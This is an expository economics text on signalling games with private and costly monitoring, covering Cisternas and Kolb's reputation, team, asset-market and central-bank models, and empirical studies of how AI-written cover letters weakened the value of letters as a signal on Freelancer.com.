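Let M be the politician's second-order belief, which is her estimate of the outlet's belief M̂. *Signaling with Private Monitoring* (Cisternas and Kolb, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, distinguishes two ways of forming it. If she can see the outlet's evidence, she forecasts by "output". Her past actions don't affect this forecast, because the evidence alone determines what the outlet believes. If she remembers acting in a more extreme way than the evidence suggests, she concludes that the noise was in her favour. If she cannot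 see the evidence, she forecasts by "input", and the more extreme her past actions, the more damaging the evidence she expects the outlet to have.

A mild vote may come from a politician with a mild bias, or from a strongly biased one who thinks the outlet suspects her bias. To interpret the vote, the outlet needs to know what she believes about her reputation. But her belief depends on her past actions, which depend on the bias the outlet is trying to estimate. So the outlet forms a belief about M, the politician needs to estimate that belief, and so on. Robert Townsend described this problem in 1983 as trying to "forecast the forecasts of others". In a model that runs over time, the list of beliefs to track could grow without limit.

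Cisternas and Kolb stop it by looking for equilibria in which the politician's action is a weighted sum,

a = β₁M + β₂L + β₃θ,

where L is the estimate of θ that someone would make from the public reports alone. The weights change over time but do not depend on chance events. Cisternas and Kolb prove that, as long as she follows such a strategy,

M = χθ + (1 − χ)L,

where χ also depends only on time and is never negative and always less than 1. Apart from public information, then, the only thing the outlet needs to know in order to work out M is θ, and it already has an estimate of that. Its belief about M is χM̂ + (1 − χ)L. The politician's belief about that belief is χM + (1 − χ)L. Every further step combines the same few quantities, so nobody has to keep track of anything new.

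For example, suppose there is no feedback, so L stays at 0, and χ is 0.4. If the outlet estimates the politician's bias at 0.5, it thinks she expects an estimate of 0.2. If her bias is actually 1, she expects an estimate of 0.4, and so she thinks the outlet believes she expects 0.16.

The proof relies on normal distributions and linear strategies, which let each player summarise a long history in a single average. It also relies on noise, which means that any evidence could have followed any action. The outlet cannot detect when the politician departs from her strategy, so it keeps applying the same formula. The politician, however, must account for her own departures. If her bias is 1 but she has always acted as though it were 0, she expects to be judged 0, although the outlet would attribute a different expectation to someone with her bias. Her strategy therefore needs separate weights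 on M and θ, even though the two move together for a politician who has never deviated.

### How much her past tells her

Without feedback, χ takes a simple form:

χ = 1 − γ/γ°,

where γ is the outlet's remaining uncertainty, meaning the variance of θ given everything it has seen, and γ° is its starting value.

The formula is easiest to derive if she always acts at a fixed multiple of her bias, αθ. By time t, the outlet's evidence Y equals αθt plus noise. The standard rules for combining normal evidence with a normal prior give

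1/γ = 1/γ° + α²t/σ_Y² and M̂ = γαY/σ_Y².

The politician does not know the noise, but she knows that it averages zero. She therefore expects an estimate of

γ × (α²t/σ_Y²) × θ = γ × (1/γ − 1/γ°) × θ = (1 − γ/γ°)θ.

If the outlet's uncertainty, γ, has fallen from 1 to 0.6, χ is 0.4. A politician with a bias of 1 expects the outlet to estimate it at 0.4, and one with a bias of 2 expects an estimate of 0.8. Both expect to be underestimated because the outlet shades its estimate towards zero to allow for errors in its evidence. Each may also be wrong about her own reputation. The variance of her error is χγ, or 0.24, a standard deviation of about 0.49.

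If the evidence had been public, both politicians would have agreed about what the outlet believed. If it pointed to an estimate of 0.5, each would have known that her reputation was 0.5, whatever she had done.

With some feedback, their beliefs are closer together than with none. Suppose that χ is 0.3 and that the public reports point to a bias of 0.5. The first politician then expects to be judged 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the second 0.95. In this game χ starts at zero, when everyone knows that the outlet has no evidence, and changes at the rate

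γα₃²(1 − χ)/σ_Y² − γχ²/σ_X²,

where α₃ is the total effect of her bias on her action. The first term is larger when her actions reveal more, since she then has more reason to think that the outlet has learned from them. The second is larger when the public reports are clearer, since she then relies on them instead of on her memory. As σ_X approaches zero, χ does too.

### The history-inference effect

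Putting the formula for M into the politician's strategy shows how strongly her action depends on her bias:

α₃ = β₃ + β₁χ.

The weight β₃ is the direct effect of her bias on her current action, holding fixed her belief about her reputation. The term β₁χ is the history-inference effect. Politicians with different biases have acted differently in the past, so they hold different beliefs about their reputations, which also makes them act differently now. This term disappears when the outlet's evidence is public.

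In the reputation game the effect is negative. A politician who believes that the outlet thinks her biased leans the other way to correct the impression, so β₁ is negative. The more biased she is, the worse she expects her reputation to be, and the more she corrects. Her actions therefore differ less from those of a less biased politician, and the outlet learns less from them. (In some other settings β₁ is positive and the same effect increases separation.)

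The table gives the equilibrium weights for an example in which γ°, σ_Y and T all equal 1, with T measured in years, and ψ is 0.9. The example has no discounting and no feedback.

| Time | χ | Direct weight, β₃ | Weight on second-order belief, β₁ | History-inference effect, β₁χ | Total weight, α₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.82 | −0.22 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Six months | 0.25 | 0.90 | −0.32 | −0.08 | 0.82 |
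| End | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.44 | −0.18 | 0.82 |

At the start, everyone knows that the outlet's estimate is zero, so there is nothing to correct. The politician still holds back, because she knows that acting on her bias will damage her reputation over the coming year. This motive weakens as the year passes, and β₃ rises to 1. Meanwhile, her current reputation becomes a better predictor of her final one, so she responds to it more strongly. Without discounting, the second change exactly offsets the first, and the total weight stays at 0.82.

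By the end of the year, a politician with a bias of 1 expects to be judged 0.4 and acts at 1 − 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.82. One with a bias of 2 expects to be judged 0.8 and acts at about 1.64. If they had known their reputations and the outlet had judged both at 0.4, each would have made the same correction, and their actions would have differed by 1.

Cisternas and Kolb prove in their Proposition 4 that these signs hold in every linear equilibrium with partial feedback. β₁ and β₂ are never positive, β₃ is positive but at most 1, and α₃ lies strictly between 0 and 1. More biased politicians therefore always act more extremely, but their actions always differ by less than their convictions do.

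The public estimate L does not appear in anyone's payoff, but the politician gives it weight β₂ because the outlet uses it to predict what she will do. Suppose an unbiased politician believes that the outlet judges her correctly, although the public reports have made her look biased. This can happen only if she has departed from her strategy in the past. The outlet assumes that she has read the reports and will lower her action to offset them. If she follows her convictions instead, her action is higher than the outlet expected, and it revises its estimate of her bias upwards. She therefore lowers her action, although she has no bias and thinks that the outlet knows it.

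### Better off not knowing

A politician who does not know her reputation cannot adjust her conduct to it, and this ought to hurt her. Proposition 5 in the working paper shows that she can nevertheless be better off. It compares no feedback with perfect feedback, assumes no discounting, and requires

ψ < σ_Y²/γ°,

so that the final reputation does not matter too much and the outlet does not start out too uncertain relative to the noise in its evidence. There is then exactly one linear equilibrium in each case, for any length of the game. Without feedback, the outlet's final belief is less precise, and the politician's expected payoff, averaged over all the biases she might have, is higher.

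The next table compares the two cases in the example, where the condition is that ψ be less than 1.

| | No feedback | Reputation known |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on her bias, start | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Weight on her bias, end | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Outlet's final uncertainty | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Cost of acting against her convictions | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Cost of her final reputation | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Total expected loss | 0.39 | 0.47 |

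The expected loss from her final reputation depends only on how much the outlet learns. Before the game starts, the expected square of M̂(T) is γ° − γ(T), the uncertainty that the outlet will remove. The outlet would always report zero if it learned nothing and her true bias if it learned everything. Because the outlet knows the politician's strategy and allows for her corrections when it interprets her actions, she can improve her reputation on average only by making those actions less informative. When she has no feedback, the history-inference effect makes them less informative, and it accounts for 0.03 of her gain of 0.08.

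The other 0.05 comes from her conduct during the year. A politician who can see her reputation reacts whenever it changes, even if an error by one of the outlet's sources caused the change. Each reaction takes her away from her convictions. The outlet expects these reactions, so they add to her loss without misleading it. If she could promise to follow her convictions all year, her expected loss would be 0.45, less than the 0.47 she incurs when she sees her reputation and tries to manage it. Without feedback, however, managing her reputation reduces her loss from 0.45 to 0.39.

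In this example, every type of politician is better off without feedback, not only those with a strong bias. An unbiased politician expects a loss of 0.22 without feedback and 0.25 with it, and one with a bias of 2 expects a loss of 0.93 without it and 1.14 with it.

Any one politician would still gain from secretly seeing the outlet's internal assessments, as long as the outlet went on interpreting her actions as before. She could correct a bad impression when there was one and relax when there was not, and her expected loss would fall from 0.39 to 0.37. But if the outlet knew that she had the assessments, it would interpret her actions differently and her loss would rise to 0.47. Ignorance therefore helps her only if the outlet is convinced that she cannot see the assessments. She is in a similar position to the student who would like to promise to refuse early job offers. The problem does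 not arise in the model, because what she can see is fixed.

### Who loses

The outlet wants its estimate to be accurate at every moment. When the politician has no feedback, the estimate is less accurate by the end of the year, but in the example it is slightly more accurate for the first five and a half months. This is because a politician who knows her reputation is especially careful at the start, when a bad impression has the most time to do damage, so her actions reveal less. Averaged over the year, the outlet's expected squared error is 0.764 without feedback and 0.757 with it, so the lack of feedback makes the estimate only slightly worse overall.

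Without feedback, people who rely on the final report lose more, because whoever decides on the reappointment is left with an uncertainty of 0.60 instead of 0.56. People who dislike biased conduct lose as well. The politician moderates her behaviour less when she cannot see what the outlet thinks of her, so the average square of her action is 0.68 instead of 0.63. The model gives no payoff to voters, so her gain does not show that society would be better off if journalists kept their assessments from the politicians they cover.

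### How far the result extends

The condition on ψ is sufficient for the result, but in the example it is far from necessary. Without feedback, the outlet ends up less well informed if ψ is below about 3.1 and better informed if ψ is above that. At ψ = 5, a politician who knows her reputation is so cautious early on that the outlet's final uncertainty is 0.81, compared with 0.78 without feedback. For large ψ, she can still benefit from not knowing her reputation, even though the outlet learns more about her. At ψ = 5, her expected loss is 1.33 without feedback and 2.22 with it, because the constant corrections she makes when she has feedback add so much to her loss.

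A politician who wants to look extreme, for whom ψ is negative, can also be better off without feedback. Cisternas and Kolb note that if ψ is only slightly negative, the history-inference effect changes sign. More biased politicians expect a more extreme reputation and exaggerate more to build on it. The outlet therefore learns more when they have no feedback, and they now want it to learn. With ψ = −0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the outlet's final uncertainty is 0.43 without feedback and 0.47 with it, and the politician's expected payoff is 0.26 without feedback and 0.24 with it.

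Proposition 5 does not rank the cases in between, where the politician sees noisy reports, or cover discounting. The published abstract is suitably cautious in saying that such people "may benefit from not knowing their reputations".

### When an equilibrium exists

The paper shows that a linear equilibrium exists in the two extreme cases, however long the game lasts. With partial feedback, it shows this only for games up to a certain length.

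The equilibrium is hard to solve for because its conditions apply at different dates. The outlet's uncertainty γ and the weight χ have known starting values, then change according to how much the politician's actions reveal. The weights in her strategy are determined at the end, when she has no future left to consider, and have to be worked out backwards from there. Each set of paths depends on the other. When only one quantity has to be traced forwards, a standard method is to guess its final value, work backwards, and adjust the guess until the resulting starting value matches the known one. This works without feedback, because γ determines χ, but with partial feedback the two can change separately, so adjusting a single number is not enough.

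Cisternas and Kolb instead guess the entire paths of γ and χ. They use these paths to calculate the politician's strategy backwards from the end, then use that strategy to calculate new paths forwards from the start. An equilibrium is a pair of paths that this procedure leaves unchanged. They use Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which applies to functions as well as numbers, to prove that such a pair exists.

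The no-feedback example shows the idea on a small scale. There, the equilibrium has to satisfy two equations, with χ and γ taking their values at the end of the year:

α₃ = 1/(1 + ψχγ) and γ = 1/(1 + α₃²).

Suppose we guess that the outlet's final uncertainty will be 0.5. The first equation then gives a weight on her bias of 0.816, and the second gives a final uncertainty of 0.600. Repeating the calculation with 0.600 gives 0.597, and further rounds barely change the result.

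For the general model, the procedure is sure to work if the game is shorter than a threshold inversely proportional to γ°. Doubling the outlet's initial uncertainty therefore halves the length for which the theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The threshold applies at any discount rate. For games with a terminal payoff, such as this one, the proof may also require ψ to be less than some constant divided by γ°. The procedure works under these conditions because, over a short enough period or with little to learn, the politician's weights stay close to the values they would have if she ignored the future.

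The theorem does not show that equilibria disappear in longer games. Cisternas and Kolb called a similar threshold in the earlier version a "crude lower bound". The theorem also leaves open whether there are several linear equilibria with partial feedback, and whether there are any nonlinear ones.

### What the players have to know

The model assumes that the outlet cares only about the accuracy of its current report, but Cisternas and Kolb show that it would behave the same way if it also cared about future accuracy. Publishing a false estimate could mislead the politician, but it would not make her later actions more informative, so the outlet would gain nothing.

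The assumption that the outlet's reports are public is harder to relax. If the politician alone received them, with noise that the outlet could not see, the outlet would have to recall its past reports to guess what she believed. Those reports reflected its beliefs at the time, which may differ from its current ones. The politician would then need a belief about the outlet's past beliefs as well as its present one, and the list of beliefs to track would start to grow again. Cisternas and Kolb leave open whether that version is solvable. A bias that changed over time would also add to the list.

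They also ask whether people would really use strategies more complicated than the ones in their model. The same question applies to the strategies in the model. Spence's employers can learn from experience, and so could the participants in the Pittsburgh experiment, though many of them still did not reach the equilibrium. A politician without feedback cannot learn this way, yet she has to know how the outlet turns evidence into an estimate that she never sees. The outlet, in turn, has to know how she corrects a reputation that she can only guess at.

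A laboratory experiment could test the central prediction by telling some senders what receivers think of them and leaving others to guess. Late in the game, when only current reputation matters, informed senders with a strong bias should correct their behaviour no more than informed senders with a weak bias and the same reputation. Among uninformed senders, those with a strong bias should correct it more. The experimenter could also ask uninformed senders how they expect to be judged. If their answers do not depend on how they have acted, there is no history-inference effect.

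## Private monitoring in a team, an asset market and a central bank

When the politician cannot see her reputation, the history-inference effect makes her actions less informative. The effect makes actions more informative when a sender wants to move with the receiver's belief instead of against it. Cisternas and Kolb study three settings of this kind: a team game in their 2023 staff report, a central bank in the published article, and an asset market in both.

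### A leader and a follower

In a staff report revised in 2023, Cisternas and Kolb describe a leader who has to adapt her organisation to new economic conditions. She knows the conditions, θ, but her follower knows only how likely each value is. At every moment she chooses an action a and he chooses an action â. Her payoff is

−(a − θ)² − (a − â)²,

so she loses both from failing to adapt and from being out of step with him. He only wants to match her, and his payoff is −(â − a)². He sees her actions through noise of strength σ. If she could simply tell him θ, both would choose it and lose nothing, so the model applies to know-how that is hard to put into words.

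A leader who faces a higher θ takes higher actions. Without feedback, she therefore expects her follower to have formed a higher estimate of θ and to be acting on it. She raises her own action further to stay close to him, so the history-inference effect is positive.

Proposition 3 in the staff report compares no feedback with perfect feedback when nobody discounts the future. Without feedback, the follower ends up with a more precise belief about θ, but the leader's expected payoff is lower. This holds however long the game lasts, so the lower payoff is not due to the follower having too little time to use what he has learned. The table gives an example in which the game lasts four units of time, and σ and the follower's initial uncertainty both equal 1.

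| | No feedback | Leader sees the follower's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the new conditions, start | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Weight on the new conditions, end | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Follower's final uncertainty | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Cost of failing to adapt | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Cost of miscoordination | 1.22 | 0.96 |
| Leader's total loss | 1.43 | 1.25 |

(The costs do not all add up exactly because of rounding.)

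A leader who can see the follower starts by pushing well ahead of him, because anything he learns early will help for the rest of the game. As the end approaches, she has less to gain from teaching him, and she settles halfway between θ and his estimate. A leader without feedback cannot see his estimate, so she cannot adjust to it. At the end, her direct weight on θ is also 0.50, but the history-inference effect adds 0.27.

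Miscoordination costs more without feedback precisely because the follower learns more. Let α be the weight on θ in the leader's action and γ the follower's remaining uncertainty. The gap between their actions is α times the error in his estimate, so its expected square is α²γ. His uncertainty falls at the rate α²γ²/σ². The cost at each moment is therefore σ² times the proportional rate at which his uncertainty is falling, and over the whole game it adds up to

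σ² ln(γ°/γ_T),

where γ° is his initial uncertainty and γ_T his final uncertainty. In the example, this is ln(1/0.30), or about 1.22, without feedback and ln(1/0.38), or about 0.96, with it.

The follower learns only when the leader does something he did not expect, which also puts them out of step. If she always did what he expected, they would lose nothing from miscoordination, but he would learn nothing and she would lose 4 from failing to adapt. The same formula gives the follower's total loss, since he cares only about matching her. He too is worse off without feedback, although he ends up knowing more. Judging the two teams by how well the follower understood the new conditions would therefore favour the one that performed worse.

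The staff report finds that, with partial feedback and some discounting, the weight on θ changes direction over time. It typically rises at first, as the leader comes to expect her follower to understand more, and then falls as coordination becomes more important than teaching.

These results depend on how the follower responds. In the 2020 version, Cisternas and Kolb consider a follower who overreacts, answering each action with one and a half times as much. If the game is long enough, the leader at first acts lower when she thinks his estimate is high, to limit his reaction. The history-inference effect is therefore negative early on, as it is for the politician.

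### An informed trader whose orders leak

The second setting is an asset market. An insider knows an asset's true value, θ. Market makers see only the total flow of orders, which includes random orders from other people, and set the price equal to their best estimate of θ. If the insider buys at rate a, her payoff at each moment is

(θ − price) × a − a²/2,

where the last term is a trading cost. A second trader has the same kind of payoff but does not know θ. He sees a noisy leak of the insider's orders. Cisternas and Kolb cite Yang and Zhu (2020) for a real counterpart: trading firms that handle small investors' orders can work out roughly what large institutions are doing.

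An insider with better news has bought more, so she expects the second trader to have become more optimistic. His buying will push up the price later, which gives her a reason to buy more now, so the history-inference effect is again positive.

Even so, in the staff report's example she trades less aggressively on her information than she would without a leak. Her purchases now raise the price twice, first when market makers see her order and again when the second trader acts on what he learns from it. To keep future prices down, she reduces the direct weight on θ by more than the history-inference effect adds.

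Prices can nevertheless respond more strongly to orders, because the second trader's orders also carry information about θ. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than its price, and the insider would buy at a rate of 0.9 without a leak but 0.8 with one. If the second trader has learned enough to close 30 per cent of the gap on average, he buys at an average rate of 0.3. Together they buy at an average rate of 1.1, so a given surge in orders is stronger evidence that the price is too low.

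At the start, the second trader has learned nothing, and only the insider's caution matters. In the example, orders therefore move the price less at first than they would without a leak, and more later. Proposition 7 in the staff report states that in any linear equilibrium with a leak, orders move the price more at least part of the time.

This is because market makers learn faster when orders move the price more. If orders never moved the price more than they would without a leak, market makers would end up at least as uncertain about the asset's value as they would be without one. But at the last moment the insider no longer worries about future prices, so for a given gap between value and price she buys as much as she would without a leak, and the second trader's purchases add to hers. Orders would then be more informative, and market makers would have at least as much to learn from them,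 so orders would have to move the price more, which contradicts the assumption.

In this model, prices can react sharply to orders when the insider is holding back and someone else is trading on her leaked orders. A regulator might mistake this pattern for heavy trading by insiders.

These results require the insider to have a trading cost. In the 2020 version, where only the second trader has such a cost, there is no linear equilibrium, however noisy the leak. The second trader's later orders would keep pushing the price towards θ, so the insider would want to trade before those orders arrived. Since she can trade at any instant, she would use up all her information in the first instant.

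### A central bank that does not know what people expect

The inflation game in the published article starts from a problem that Kydland and Prescott described in 1977 and Barro and Gordon in 1983. A central bank can raise output by creating more inflation than people expected when they set wages. Wage-setters know this, so they expect more inflation from the start. The bank then creates the inflation they expect, and output does not rise. The amount by which this inflation exceeds the ideal rate is called the inflationary bias.

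A one-shot example shows how it arises. Suppose the ideal inflation rate is 2 per cent, each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one unit, and the bank wants output one unit above its natural level. Its payoff is

−(inflation − 2)² − (inflation − expected inflation − 1)²,

while wage-setters want their forecast to be as accurate as possible. If they expect 2 per cent, the bank does best by choosing 2.5. If they expect 2.5, it chooses 2.75. Only at 3 per cent does it choose what they expect. Inflation is then a point too high and output is no higher, so the bank loses 2. If it could commit to 2 per cent, it would lose only 1.

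This payoff is the same as the leader's in the team game, except for the output target. The bank privately knows the ideal rate, and wage-setters learn about it from noisy evidence of the bank's past actions. A bank that has created more inflation thinks wage-setters expect more, so it has to create more again to keep output from falling. The history-inference effect is therefore positive here too.

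*The Central Banking Beauty Contest* (2024), a Liberty Street Economics blog post in which Cisternas and Kolb explain the inflation game, compares central banks with more and less accurate data on what people expect. The next table extends the one-shot example to a year of continuous policy with no discounting. Wage-setters' initial uncertainty about the ideal rate and the noise in their evidence are both 1.

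| Time | Inflationary bias, expectations known | Inflationary bias, no data on expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Six months | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| End | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bias grows over the year in both columns. An early surprise raises the inflation that wage-setters expect for the rest of the year, which makes later surprises worse for the bank. This restrains the bank, but less so as the end of the year approaches.

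The bias is larger when the bank has no data on expectations, because expectations then respond less to surprises. Suppose wage-setters see evidence of higher inflation and raise their estimate of the ideal rate by one point. If the bank can see this, they know it will partly go along with their new expectations, so they raise their inflation forecast by the full point. If the bank cannot see it, they know policy will not react to what they have just learned, and at the start of the example they raise their forecast by only 0.57 points. Their estimate of the ideal rate also moves a little less after a surprise. An early surprise therefore raises expected inflation about half as much as it would if the bank knew their expectations, so the bank creates more inflation.

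In the chart that Liberty Street Economics published, the bank with the worst data starts with the largest bias but later has a smaller one than the bank with moderately inaccurate data. With worse data, a bank relies more on its memory of its own policy, which strengthens the history-inference effect. Wage-setters can then learn more from the bank's actions and respond more strongly to them. Surprises again become harmful to the bank, and its bias falls relative to the other bank's.

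Making surveys of expectations accurate enough should therefore reduce the bias, but a modest improvement in very poor data could increase it for part of the time. The abstract of the published article claims only that biases "can be larger". The chart is based on the model, not on inflation data.

Cisternas and Kolb do not test any of the three applications empirically. The team game would be the easiest to test, since an experimenter could choose θ, pay both players according to the model and vary only whether leaders see their followers' actions. Without this feedback, followers should finish with better estimates of θ but earn less.

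### When the receiver has to pay to look

In all these models the receiver watches the sender even when he expects to learn nothing. In *Costly monitoring in signaling games* (Denti, 2021), the receiver instead chooses how much evidence of the sender's action to buy before seeing any of it, and more informative evidence costs more.

Denti illustrates the consequences with an example from Cho and Kreps. Ann is surly with 90 per cent probability and otherwise a wimp. She chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and Bob then decides whether to challenge her to a duel, which he wants only if she is a wimp. A surly Ann prefers beer and a wimp prefers quiche, but both care twice as much about avoiding the duel as about breakfast. If Bob sees the breakfast for free, in one equilibrium both types eat quiche because he would challenge anyone who drank beer.

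If Bob must give up any payoff to find out what Ann had for breakfast, this equilibrium disappears. He already expects quiche, so he does not check, and a surly Ann can drink beer without his knowing. Both types always drinking beer is not an equilibrium either, because Bob would again not check and the wimp would switch to quiche.

But there is an equilibrium close to the second case. Suppose checking lowers Bob's payoff by 0.01, and winning a duel against a wimp raises it by 1.

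1. The surly type always drinks beer. The wimp eats quiche one time in ten, so a check catches a wimp eating quiche with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which just covers its cost.
2. Bob checks half the time. A wimp who eats quiche enjoys her breakfast but has an even chance of a duel, which leaves her exactly as well off as with beer.

As the cost of checking falls towards zero, the share of wimps who eat quiche does too. In the limit, everyone drinks beer, which is also the equilibrium the Intuitive Criterion selects.

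Bearman (2023), in *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*, proves that if a pooling equilibrium has a non-zero index, the game still has an equilibrium close to it when a small enough monitoring cost is added. The index is a number from topology, and when it is not zero, small changes in the game's payoffs always leave an equilibrium close to the original. Some pooling equilibria with an index of zero also survive in this sense.

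Bearman took the idea from an older debate. Bagwell argued in 1995 that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second player sees the first move with even a slight error. Van Damme and Hurkens replied that the first player keeps nearly all of the advantage once players can randomise.

Some refinements restrict what receivers may believe after an unexpected action. Denti's main theorem shows that these refinements don't change the possible outcomes when receivers must pay for evidence. A receiver never buys evidence that could only reveal an unexpected action, so he never has to interpret one.

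This does not always favour the equilibrium that the refinements select. Suppose an employer wants to pay each worker what she is worth but has to pay a little to check her education. He has no reason to check if nobody acquires education, and workers have no reason to acquire education if he never checks. Pooling at zero education is therefore an equilibrium at any positive cost of checking, although the Intuitive Criterion rules it out in the two-type example. Separation can also survive if checking is cheap, because the employer then learns something useful from it. Costly monitoring gives some support to Stiglitz's doubts about discarding the pooling equilibrium, but it does not show which outcome to expect.

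Denti cites a 2016 study by Bartoš, Bauer, Chytilová and Matějka, who found that employers pay limited attention to applicants' CVs and showed that this may lead to discrimination. The study does not test Denti's theorem, but it supports his premise that employers economise on attention. If employers rarely read the CVs of one group, able people in that group have less reason to acquire qualifications, and employers who then find few qualified applicants in the group have less reason to start reading its CVs.

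## Cover letters written by AI: a signal that became cheap for everyone

Spence's able workers can prove themselves because the signal costs them less than it costs others. A technology that makes the signal almost free for everyone removes this advantage. Suppose low types produce 1 and high types produce 2, and writing a tailored cover letter costs a low type 1.2 in effort and a high type 0.5. The letter raises the wage by 1, so only high types write one. If software can write an equally good letter for 0.05, low types will send one too, and employers can no longer tell the types apart. As with education, employers could still tell them apart at a lower cost if high types kept their relative advantage and had room to improve their letters.

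### What employers paid for a good letter

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people around the world for short jobs such as building a web page. Applicants submit a price, called a bid, and a short letter. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the website added its own one-click tool for writing letters. Employers cannot see which applicants have used it.

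The website records clicks, so Galdin and Silbert could measure effort as the time between a worker's first look at the job description and her application. Before ChatGPT the average was 1.47 minutes, and half of the applicants took less than 42 seconds.

To measure the signal, they had a language model score each letter on nine questions. Five concern tailoring, such as whether the applicant has understood the goal of the job, and count double. The other four concern general qualities such as clear English. A letter that is nearly identical to another by the same worker gets no points for tailoring. The total runs from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

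| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time per application, minutes | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Price cut that helps as much as one standard deviation of score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in chance of a five-star completion per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | None |

The third row comes from a statistical model of employers' choices among the applications they probably read. The standard deviation of scores rose from about 3 points to more than 4.5, so the value of a single point fell even more, from roughly $9 to $3. Before ChatGPT, tailoring was worth far more to employers than general quality, at $27 against $7 for one standard deviation of each. (The text of the paper calls the second effect statistically insignificant, but the estimate is seven times its standard error.)

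These letters worked much like education in Spence's model. When the same worker spent longer on an application, her letter usually scored higher, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Controlling for time spent shrinks the link between score and completion by about 40 per cent, so employers had partly been using the letter to judge effort they could not see.

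With the website's AI tool, a higher score no longer meant that a worker had spent more time on the letter. Letters written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, and the more time a worker spent on one, the lower it scored. Scores varied more than before, but employers could learn less from the differences.

The number of applications per job also doubled, from 29 to 63, so employers may have cared less about letters because they had too many to read. Restricting the analysis to applications they probably read reduces this problem but does not remove it. The completion figures cover only workers who were hired, and employers may have hired some of them despite a weak letter for reasons that do not appear in the data.

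### Recovering ability from bids and effort

The comparison does not show how able the hired workers were, or what would have happened if letters had lost all their value and nothing else had changed. To answer these questions, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the data from before ChatGPT.

Each worker has an ability a and a cost c, which is the least she would accept for doing the job. She chooses a bid b and an effort e, and wins the job with probability P(b, e). Her expected payoff is

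P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2 exp(a)).

An extra minute of effort is less burdensome for a more able worker, which is the model's version of single crossing. Effort raises the letter's expected score, and employers see the score but not the effort.

If workers choose their bids and efforts optimally, those choices reveal their costs and abilities. At the best bid, asking for another dollar gains as much as it loses:

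b − c = P / (fall in P per extra dollar).

At the best effort, another minute costs as much as it brings in:

e / exp(a) = (b − c) × (rise in P per extra minute).

Suppose a worker bids $150 and has a 2 per cent chance of winning, which would fall by 0.02 percentage points if she asked for a dollar more. The first condition gives a margin of 0.02/0.0002 = $100, so her cost is $50. If another minute would raise her chance by half a percentage point, it would add 50 cents to her expected profit. She stopped after two minutes, so e/exp(a) = 2/exp(a) = 0.5 and exp(a) = 4. A worker in the same position who stopped after one minute would have exp(a) = 2. In the model, the worker who spent two minutes has the higher ability because she found the second minute worthwhile.

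Galdin and Silbert estimated P by simulating many contests between real applicants. They used the resulting ability estimates to work out what employers could infer from each score and how much they would pay for ability. One standard deviation of ability was worth about $52 to an employer. The correlation between ability and score was 0.55, while applicants' country, reputation and time of arrival, which employers could observe, explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. More able workers tended to have higher costs (correlation 0.19).

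The model assumes single crossing, so its estimates cannot test that assumption. A worker who spends two minutes on a letter may be keen or short of other work, but the model would still classify her as able. Estimated ability does predict five-star completion among hired workers, which supports the model. The cost estimates are less convincing because they imply that more than a quarter of the workers would pay to do the job. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to the value of building a reputation, which the model leaves out.

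### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market with the same workers and jobs but no letters. Applicants choose only a price, and employers judge ability from country, reputation and time of arrival. The market with letters used for comparison is also simulated.

| Outcome | Effect of removing letters |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
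| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5%, from $108 to $103 |
| Share of jobs filled | From 40.9% to 40.2% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | Up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lose most. Employers hire them 24 per cent less often, because these workers relied on their letters to justify a high price. Workers in the bottom fifth for ability and the top fifth for cost get hired 39 per cent more often, though still rarely. Employers get less able workers but pay them less, and the two effects nearly cancel.

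Total surplus falls slightly when the signal disappears, unlike in Spence's basic model. Workers no longer spend time on letters, but employers lose information that had helped them choose the right person for the job. If able workers had been cheaper to hire, competition on price would have selected many of them anyway.

The actual market did not go this far, since employers still placed some value on a better letter in 2024. Winning bids on the website fell by 4.6 per cent between the two periods, close to the simulated figure. But bids in general fell by 4.4 per cent, so the match may be a coincidence.

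### What happened when the tool arrived

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of the same tool with data on 5.8 million applications to programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many important words a letter shares with the job description. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so Cui and colleagues could compare workers with and without access, before and after the launch.

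Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most from access, which narrowed the differences between applicants. Workers with access may also have received slightly more callbacks (private messages from employers), but this result does not hold under reasonable changes in the assumptions.

The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 per cent in the market as a whole, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for other letters. Employers seem to have become suspicious of tailored letters in general, although some of the other letters may have been written with ChatGPT. The fall was about 51 per cent among employers who had recently hired on the website and 28 per cent among the rest. The fall began in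 the first month, and Cui and colleagues saw no large increase in applications after the launch, so employers' workload is a less likely explanation here than in the longer comparison.

Employers put 22 per cent more weight on a worker's reputation when deciding whom to contact. The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and a completed project did not visibly change, nor did bids or winning prices.

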